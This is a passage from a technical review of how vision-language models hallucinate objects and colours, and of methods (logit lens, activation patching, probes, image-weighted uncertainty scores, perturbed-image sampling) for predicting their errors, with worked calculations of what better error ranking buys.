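With the same 3-billion-parameter language model, CLIP and DINOv2 both score 87.7% on POPE. On VHBench-10, however, DINOv2 makes about a quarter as many colour errors as CLIP but about 50% more errors in reading text. Overall POPE scores, like those Xu and colleagues report, can hide such differences.

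An encoder's original training only partly predicts its mistakes. Vary was trained to read text, but it does no better on text than ConvNeXt, a general-purpose encoder. It also makes the most colour errors.

These differences are good evidence that the choice of encoder affects what a model gets wrong. They don't fully isolate the encoder's effect, because fine-tuning also produces a different language model for each encoder.

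The error categories are also imprecise. In one published example of a colour error, GPT-4o-mini edited a caption by changing the bananas on a slice of toast to kiwi and one brand of nut butter to another, so a model could reject the edited caption without noticing any colour. The language model may also prefer one caption because it sounds more natural. Scoring both captions without the picture would show how often this happens.

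### A blue banana

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used pictures edited to contradict what a model would expect. The set has 493 objects with altered colours, such as a blue banana, and 727 examples in which the usual size difference between two objects is reversed. They tested ten models, which they describe as having between 7 and 72 billion parameters, although BLIP-2's language model has only 2.7 billion.

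Like Veikherman and colleagues, they applied the model's output layer to earlier hidden states, a method called the logit lens. At each decoder layer, they compared the scores of the visual answer ("blue") and the expected one ("yellow"). On average, the visual answer took a stable lead between 36% and 71% of the way through the decoder, depending on the model. At the last layer, it had the higher score for 58% to 96% of the colour pictures.

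If the failures came from poor perception, the model should distinguish less clearly between the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one when it answers wrongly. The researchers therefore measured the distance between the decoder's hidden states for the two pictures, before the visual answer became the leading answer. Across the ten models, the average distance in successful cases was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average in failures. Six models showed no significant difference. In three others, the distance was greater for failures, the opposite of what poor perception would produce.

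The exception was LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Xu and colleagues studied. Its average distance was 20% greater in successful cases ($p = 0.002$), although it had only 33 failures.

Some of the other comparisons may be unreliable because of how the study defines failure. It judges success by the scores at the last layer, and by that measure InternVL2 succeeded on 58% of the colour pictures and Qwen2-VL on 75%. But in a later experiment with held-out pictures from the same set, their baseline accuracies were 83.6% and 88.4%. The models therefore probably gave correct answers to some of the questions counted as failures, which would make the successes and failures look more alike.

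The researchers also trained linear probes on the hidden states of the seven smaller models. Their AUROC was between 0.865 and 1 a tenth of the way through the decoder, and at least 0.987 about halfway through. The probes' average confidence differed by no more than 0.022 between successes and failures.

This is strong evidence if the probes had to identify the colour. But according to the paper's limitations section, probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test, so these probes may have learned to tell edited pictures from originals. They could do that from traces of the editing, without recognising blue.

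If the decoder does contain the colour, though, the encoder must have supplied it, because the question doesn't mention blue. We can therefore learn something about the encoder from a positive result in the decoder.

Two of the study's striking statistics are weaker evidence than they appear. Distance barely predicted success, with an AUROC of 0.528 over 3,451 combinations of model and picture. But the models' average distances range from about 4 to 179. Unless the researchers rescaled them, which they don't mention, the pooled result mostly compares models and could hide a relationship within each one. The gap between the two answers' scores at the last layer tracked success much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. But the study counts a case as successful when this gap is positive, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed.

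### Replacing the banana's states

To test cause and effect, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They ran each model on the yellow banana and saved the states from one decoder layer. They then ran it on the blue banana and inserted the saved states. In nine models, this changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the visual answer to the expected answer.

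| States replaced | Answers changed to the expected one |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image positions only | 51–84% |
| Text positions only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The image positions therefore account for nearly all of the effect. Xu and colleagues would expect this, since giving the model the image states of a yellow banana makes it say "yellow".

The experiment mainly changes correct answers into wrong ones, so it doesn't explain why the model answers "yellow" when it has the states of a blue banana. None of the 900 runs changed a wrong answer into a correct one, which is unsurprising because the inserted states come from a picture whose content and the prior both favor "yellow".

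A better test would start with a picture that the model got wrong, such as a blue banana that it called yellow. Researchers could replace the states from that picture with those from another picture of a blue banana that the model described correctly. If the answer changed to "blue", the original states must have lacked something that the second picture's states provided.

The study also tested whether adding a fixed vector to the hidden states could correct failures. One version used the average difference between edited and ordinary pictures, and another used selected features from a sparse autoencoder. Adding these vectors raised the accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points on 293 test pictures. InternVL2 gained the most, with 14 wrong answers corrected and three right answers spoiled, which cut its errors by just under a quarter.

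These gains may be slightly overstated because they come from the best of five layers for each model. The test pictures all had altered colours, so the results don't show whether the same change would make a model misreport the colour of an ordinary banana.

The choice of layer also complicates the claim that the problem lies only in the final decision. For InternVL2, adding the average difference at layer 3 improved accuracy by 3.4 points, while adding it near the point where the visual answer takes the lead gained at most 0.3. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that the states are easier to change before the two answers start to compete. The early intervention may instead have strengthened evidence of the colour that was too weak in some pictures.

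Even if the study is right about these pictures, its conclusion may not apply to small or unclear details. The altered colour is easy to encode because it usually covers a whole object and many patches. A fork half-hidden under a napkin would be much harder to perceive. The size pictures add little evidence, because the models' answers about which object was bigger and which was smaller agreed only 48% to 54% of the time.

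### Weak evidence against a strong prior

Faulty features and language priors can also cause an error together. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed that visual uncertainty makes models rely more on language priors. They gradually added noise to a picture of a black banana. As the picture became less clear, "black" became less probable and the model increasingly favoured "yellow" and "green". With noisy pictures, models also invented more objects that were common in the training data or usually appeared alongside something in the image.

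Their method, Visual Contrastive Decoding, uses a noisy copy $x'$ of the image $x$ to find out which answers the prior favours. It then adjusts the score, or logit, of each possible next word $y$:

$$\text{new score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid x').$$

One method lowers a word's score if the model also gives that word a high probability when the image is barely visible. It raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points without changing the encoder or the language model.

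A simple model shows why both sides could find support for their explanation. Let $E$ be the strength of the visual evidence for "blue" and $B$ the strength of the prior in favour of "yellow":

$$\log\frac{P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{yellow})} = E - B.$$

Suppose $E = 2$ and $B = 3$. If "blue" and "yellow" are the only possible answers, "blue" has a probability of 27% and the model says "yellow". A better encoder that raised $E$ to 4 would increase the probability of "blue" to 73%. Reducing $B$ to 1 would have the same effect. One group could therefore improve the features and blame the encoder, while another could weaken the prior and blame the language model.

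Under this model, a probe can succeed even when the visual evidence is too weak to change the answer. If $E$ is always 2 for blue bananas and 0 for yellow ones, a probe can tell them apart perfectly, but the vision-language model will still answer "yellow" whenever $B$ is greater than 2.

This limits how well encoder features can give early warning of a wrong answer. They may show that the evidence is weak, but the strength of the prior depends on the question.

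### Errors on ordinary photographs

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that LLaVA-1.5-7B made when describing 500 undamaged COCO photographs. Seo and colleagues had masked patches that looked uncertain inside the encoder. Wang and colleagues instead waited until the model mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, then found the patches that had received the most attention from the object's name in layers 20 to 27. They masked these patches in the photograph and asked the model for a new description.

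If the invented object disappeared, they attributed the error to visual uncertainty. In one example, the model had mistaken a round, ceramic-looking area for a bowl. If the object remained, they attributed the error to a contextual prior, as when a model adds a microwave to a description of a kitchen. They attributed about twice as many errors to visual uncertainty as to contextual priors.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring what causes errors on ordinary photographs. But when an object disappears after masking, faulty features aren't necessarily the cause. The encoder may have represented the masked region correctly, as with the baseball in Che and colleagues' example of a nonexistent glove. Faulty features could also be the cause even when the object remains, if another unclear part of the image also suggested it.

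Changing the picture may also remove an invented object simply because the model writes a different description. Suppose masking random patches would remove 30% of all invented objects. If $s$ is the share that really depends on the masked region, then

$$s + 0.3(1-s) = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad s \approx 0.52.$$

The ratio would fall from 2:1 to nearly 1:1. The real effect of random masking could be larger or smaller, but without measuring it we can't treat two-thirds as the share of errors caused by the masked region.

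The researchers also applied the logit lens to the patches that received the most attention. The decoded words usually matched the object in the description when the object was real, but usually didn't when the model had invented it. A detector based on this difference reached an F1 of 0.793, compared with 0.684 for the best of three existing methods. It can run only after the model has named an object, so it can't give a warning before the model answers.

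The detector could also miss cases where the image features themselves suggest the wrong object, as the papaya patches did in Che and colleagues' fruit stand example.

For errors from visual uncertainty, the remedy keeps the patches masked. For errors from a contextual prior, it also gives more weight to the words decoded from the patch that received the most attention. It reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions containing an invented object from 49.8% to 26.8%. The share of real objects mentioned on AMBER stayed almost the same (51.2% compared with 51.0%), so the model didn't improve just by naming fewer objects.

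A more direct test of faulty features would improve the image features while keeping the question and the language model the same. For each error, researchers could compute new vectors for the relevant object from a closer crop of the original photograph and substitute them for the old ones. They would also need to do this for an unrelated region, to measure how often any substitution changes the answer. Asking the user for a better photograph could help with the errors that only the closer view of the relevant object corrected.

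## What the early signal adds to signals read later

A system deciding whether to ask for a better photograph can use later signals as well as encoder features. Once the language model has processed the question, the system can examine its attention or hidden states. Once the model has answered, the system can check the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, or ask again and see whether the answer changes. The first of these, token probability, is the usual baseline and takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated it. An early score from the encoder features therefore has to catch errors that later signals miss, or save enough computation to make up for being worse at ranking answers by their risk of error.

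### What a better ranking buys

In HALP, the average AUROC was 0.694 for encoder features and 0.873 for prompt-end states. To see what such a gap means in practice, suppose 10% of a model's answers would be wrong and the system declines to answer the riskiest 20% of questions. Suppose also that the risk scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of errors follow one with mean $d$ and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random error's score and a random correct answer's score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

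$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. An AUROC of 0.69 gives $d = 0.70$. The system declines when the score exceeds a threshold $t$, which has to satisfy

$$0.1\,[1-\Phi(t-d)] + 0.9\,[1-\Phi(t)] = 0.2.$$

The solution is $t = 0.93$, which catches 41% of the errors. Out of 100 questions, the system answers 80 and gets 5.9 (7.4%) of those wrong. With an AUROC of 0.90, $d$ is 1.81 and $t$ is 1.09, so the system catches 76% of the errors and 2.9% of its answers are wrong.

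| AUROC | Errors caught | Errors among the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 10.0% |
| 0.69 | 41% | 7.4% |
| 0.78 | 54% | 5.7% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 2.9% |
| 0.96 | 90% | 1.2% |

Real scores may not follow these curves. At HALP's published threshold for Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder probe flagged about 12% of answers and caught 38% of the errors, while the normal model predicts 44% given the probe's AUROC. The table may therefore slightly overstate how well image-only scores perform.

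### Tight attention is not a sign of a correct answer

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that a tight attention map is evidence that a model has found what it needs. They applied a set of measurements they call the VLM Reliability Probe to LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They recorded how much attention the answer tokens paid to each image patch, then measured how spread out that attention was and how many separate regions it formed.

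Over 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with the spread and 0.001 with the number of regions. On POPE's adversarial questions, the AUROC was about 0.50 in all three models, slightly below the 0.53 to 0.55 for output confidence. In one example, PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight region in a photograph of a dog with a red collar, but the model answered that the dog wasn't wearing one.

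The models used the regions they attended to. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking a random 30% would show how much of that drop is specific to those patches. The attention maps also contain some information about errors that a person looking at a heatmap wouldn't see. A network trained on LLaVA's attention from all 32 layers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.725.

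Probes on the decoder's hidden states did much better on the same POPE questions, with AUROCs of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. These figures need checking because a companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, reports exactly the same three values for LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions. Two such different tests are very unlikely to give identical results. Its appendix also lists only 0.620 for a linear probe on the last hidden state. On VQAv2 and TextVQA, the probes beat output confidence in only three of six comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, output confidence reached 0.892 and the probe 0.795.

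Mann and colleagues also set selected neurons to zero. Removing the five that the LLaVA probe relied on most lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% on 200 questions, and from 100% to 91.7% on the object-identification questions among them. Removing five random neurons had no effect. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, removing the probe's top ten neurons lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and removing a random half or so of a layer's neurons lowered it by at most one point. They conclude that reliability is concentrated in a fragile late circuit in LLaVA but spread widely in the other two models.

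The evidence for that contrast is weak. A fall from 100% to 91.7% could be one question out of twelve, and the overall loss in LLaVA was four answers. The experiment also measures whether the model needs the neurons to answer, not whether those neurons hold an estimate of the answer's reliability.

### Giving more weight to words that depend on the image

Token probabilities are harder to use when an answer has several words. *HARMONY* (2025) points out that an answer's length can distort the combined score, and that some words matter more than others. In "a red bus", for example, uncertainty about "red" matters more than uncertainty about "a".

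Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, use the image to decide which words matter. Their method, VIG-TUQ, starts with the entropy $H_t$ of the model's prediction at each token. It then measures how much that prediction changes without the image ($d_t$) and how much attention the token pays to the image ($a_t$). The score for an answer of $T$ tokens is

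$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\alpha_1\frac{d_t}{\sum_i d_i} + \alpha_2\frac{a_t}{\sum_i a_i}\right)H_t,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance between the two measures. Suppose the three words have entropies of 0.1, 1.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, but if the combined weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score rises to 0.79.

Hoche and colleagues tested seven models on four sets of visual questions, including questions about radiology images and photographs taken by blind people. The average AUROC was 0.627 for a score based on maximum token probability, 0.633 for plain token entropy and 0.662 for VIG-TUQ. Under the assumptions above, an increase from 0.627 to 0.662 would reduce the error rate among the answers given from 8.4% to 7.8%.

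Almost all the gain came from the attention weights, which reached 0.656 alone. Weights based on removing the image reached 0.634. Mann and colleagues looked at where attention fell within the image, whereas the useful quantity here is each word's attention to the image as a whole, so the two results don't conflict.

When an answer has only one token, both fractions in the VIG-TUQ formula equal 1, so the ranking is the same as for plain entropy. VIG-TUQ therefore gives no extra warning when a language prior makes the model confidently call a blue banana "yellow". Hoche and colleagues had found that correct answers depend more on the image than wrong answers do, but dividing by the totals removes that difference.

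The VIG-TUQ paper describes the method as training-free, although its settings were tuned on training data for each model and dataset. When each model used one configuration for all datasets, the average gain over token entropy fell from 0.029 to 0.023. The paper says this gain exceeds the standard deviation for every model, but for Qwen3.5-2B the gain was 0.011 and the standard deviation was 0.015.

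### Taking the picture away

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the model still gives the same answer. *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* (Avestimehr, Aye and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's word probabilities before and after removing the part of the image relevant to the question. The researchers hypothesized that the probabilities barely change when an answer is unreliable. With four models on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, they report that the change in the first token's probabilities was as effective as existing probability-based methods, though not always better.

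An unchanged answer can still be correct, such as "yellow" for a banana in a photograph too dark to show colour. This kind of test measures how much an answer depends on the image, so it predicts errors only to the extent that answers that don't depend on the image tend to be wrong. *VAUQ*, by Park, Oh and colleagues, adds a similar measure to a model's evaluation of its own answers, because existing self-evaluation methods rely heavily on language priors.

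Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, use the missing image only during training. Their method, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), trains a probe on the prompt-end state at the last decoder layer. For each training question, they record this state once with the real image and once with a black one. The probe learns to predict whether the model's answer is correct, and for correct answers it pays a penalty of

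$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - (p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{black}})\big),$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{black}}$ are its confidence with each image and $\gamma$ is the required gap. If the gap should be 0.2 and the probe gives 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. A third part of the training objective improves calibration. After training, the probe needs only the real image and gives its score before the first word of the answer.

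The researchers trained on 20,000 questions about everyday scenes from the GQA dataset and tested five models with 8 billion or more total parameters on 30,514 questions. About 59% of the test questions came from six other datasets, including medical images and financial charts, so this is a stricter test than HALP's random split. The average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.557 for asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability it gave to "true". The main results include no plain token-probability score, so the gain over that baseline is unknown.

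A probe with the same design but without the two additional training terms reached 0.766, so the improvement was 0.020. On the measure used in the table, errors would fall from 6.0% to 5.6%. An ablation that removes both terms from BICR gives a lower baseline of 0.753, which makes the improvement look larger. The probe that reached 0.766 is the better comparison because Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave it the same hyperparameter search as BICR.

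Pooling the datasets also helps every probe, because some are much harder than others. On the medical, financial and college-level questions, BICR's ranking advantage was less consistent, although its calibration improved most there.

### Confident about the wrong thing

Sampling several answers can also reveal uncertainty, but it fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *Visual Semantic Entropy* gives the example of a bag that a model called a "pouch" in every sample. When the researchers added slight noise to the photograph, the answers included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

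To find out why the samples agreed, the paper examines wrong answers to questions whose wording suggests something different from the image. It applies the logit lens to the final image-token states and measures the entropy of the predicted words. The sampled answers varied when this visual entropy was high and mostly agreed on the wrong answer when it was low. The paper attributes this to overconfident visual embeddings suppressing the variety of the answers, but comparing two groups doesn't establish the cause. The "visual embeddings" here are states inside the language model, not encoder features.

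The remedy is to draw ten answers, each from a differently perturbed copy of the image, and group them by meaning. If group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the answers and $p_k$ is a representative answer from it, the uncertainty is

$$\sum_{k \ne k'} w_k w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'}),$$

where $d$ measures the difference in meaning. Six answers of "pouch" and four of "bag", with a distance of 0.5, give $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.24$. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0.

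On A-OKVQA, the method's AUROC averaged 0.775 over five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.581 for average token probability and 0.715 for ordinary semantic entropy. The advantage over semantic entropy varied more between models on the questions whose wording conflicts with the image, where it was 0.115 for Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.005 for Gemma 3.

Some of the improvement may come from general instability rather than visual ambiguity. For Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA, the AUROC was 0.711 with no noise, 0.783 with noise over the whole image, and 0.752 with noise only outside the objects mentioned in the question and answers. Noise outside those objects therefore produced more than half of the gain seen with whole-image noise.

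### Recognising missing evidence and answering anyway

If hidden states can predict errors better than word probabilities do, models may carry signs of missing evidence that don't affect what they write. *TRAPSBench* (2026) studies this with questions about synthetic physics videos. It finds that models encode the need to abstain but fail to express it. Its judging instructions count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, and count the reply "neither" to a two-option question as abstaining.

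*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) investigates the same gap in questions about images. It uses the difference between the average prompt-end states for answerable and unanswerable questions as a direction that indicates answerability. When asked to answer directly, the models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average. The paper attributes this to training that rewards helpful, substantive replies. *Dr. No* (2026) tries to close the gap by shifting the model's activations towards abstention before it answers.

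Encoder features alone can't show whether an image contains enough evidence to answer a question, because that depends on the question. A sharp photograph of one side of a bus contains enough evidence to answer a question about the bus's colour, but none for a question about an advertisement on the other side.

### What each signal requires

| Signal | When it is available | Extra computation | Access to model internals | Labelled answers |
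|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on encoder features | Before the language model runs | Almost none | Yes | Yes |
| Probe trained with black images | Before the first word | Almost none after training | Yes | Yes |
| Change when evidence is removed | At the first word | A second run with an altered image | Token probabilities only | No |
| Shape of attention | During the answer | Little | Yes | No |
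| Token entropy weighted by the image | After the answer | About a third more time | Yes | For tuning |
| Variety of answers to noisy images | After ten more answers | Eleven answers instead of one | No | No |

The published gains can't be used to rank these methods because the baseline varies so much. Plain output confidence was close to chance on Mann and colleagues' POPE questions, but the same kind of score reached 0.892 for PaliGemma on VQAv2.

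Someone using a commercial model through an API can use only sampling and, if the provider returns token probabilities, the removal of evidence. They can't compute the early score, since providers don't usually return encoder features.

When a model's weights are open, the early score's main advantage is speed. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and its language model has 7 billion. Both process roughly 600 positions, so stopping after the encoder would save about 95% of the computation needed to process the prompt. A probe on the prompt-end state also avoids generating an answer, but it still requires the full model to process the question and image.

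This saving is useful only if the early refusals are justified. Under the earlier assumptions, if a score with an AUROC of 0.69 were used to refuse the riskiest 5% of questions, the model would have answered only about 29% of them incorrectly. Roughly seven in ten requests for a new photograph would therefore be unnecessary. That might be acceptable in a phone app where the user is still pointing the camera at the street sign, but it would be a nuisance in an archive of old photographs.

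### Whether early and late signals work better together

None of these studies tests whether adding an encoder score to a late signal predicts errors better than the late signal alone. Mann and colleagues combined only late signals, the hidden states from the last five decoder layers. This raised PaliGemma's AUROC from 0.738 to 0.752 and changed the other two models' AUROC by 0.001. *HARMONY* combines internal states with token probabilities. FUSE combines the spread of an embedding with the variety of sampled answers, but its ablation doesn't show that the image's spread helped.

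Combining the early signal with later ones could help even though the prompt-end state already depends on the image. That state is a single vector, and in Zhang's matching task the image tokens contained information that hadn't reached the answer position.

The normal model gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the separations of the early and late scores, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores among errors and, separately, among correct answers. The best weighted sum has a separation $d$ given by

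$$d^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\,d_1d_2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If the early score has an AUROC of 0.69, the late score has an AUROC of 0.90, and the two are uncorrelated, combining them gives an AUROC of 0.915 and reduces errors among the answers given from 2.9% to 2.5%. If their correlation is 0.39, which equals $d_1/d_2$, the early score adds nothing. The early score helps more when the late score is weaker. With a late AUROC of 0.78 and no correlation, combining the scores raises the AUROC to 0.82 and reduces errors from 5.7% to 4.9%.

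The results on confident visual embeddings suggest that the correlation between early and later signals may not be low. When the model answered wrongly in that experiment, low visual entropy in the image-token states coincided with little variety in the sampled answers, so a system using both signals would often miss the error. This might not hold for encoder features.

Researchers could test this directly by splitting HALP's data by image, then training one probe on the prompt-end state and another on that state together with $\bar{u}$. The difference in AUROC within each benchmark would show what the encoder features add. They could also train a third probe with the values of $\bar{u}$ shuffled between images, to check that any improvement came from the image rather than from the larger input.
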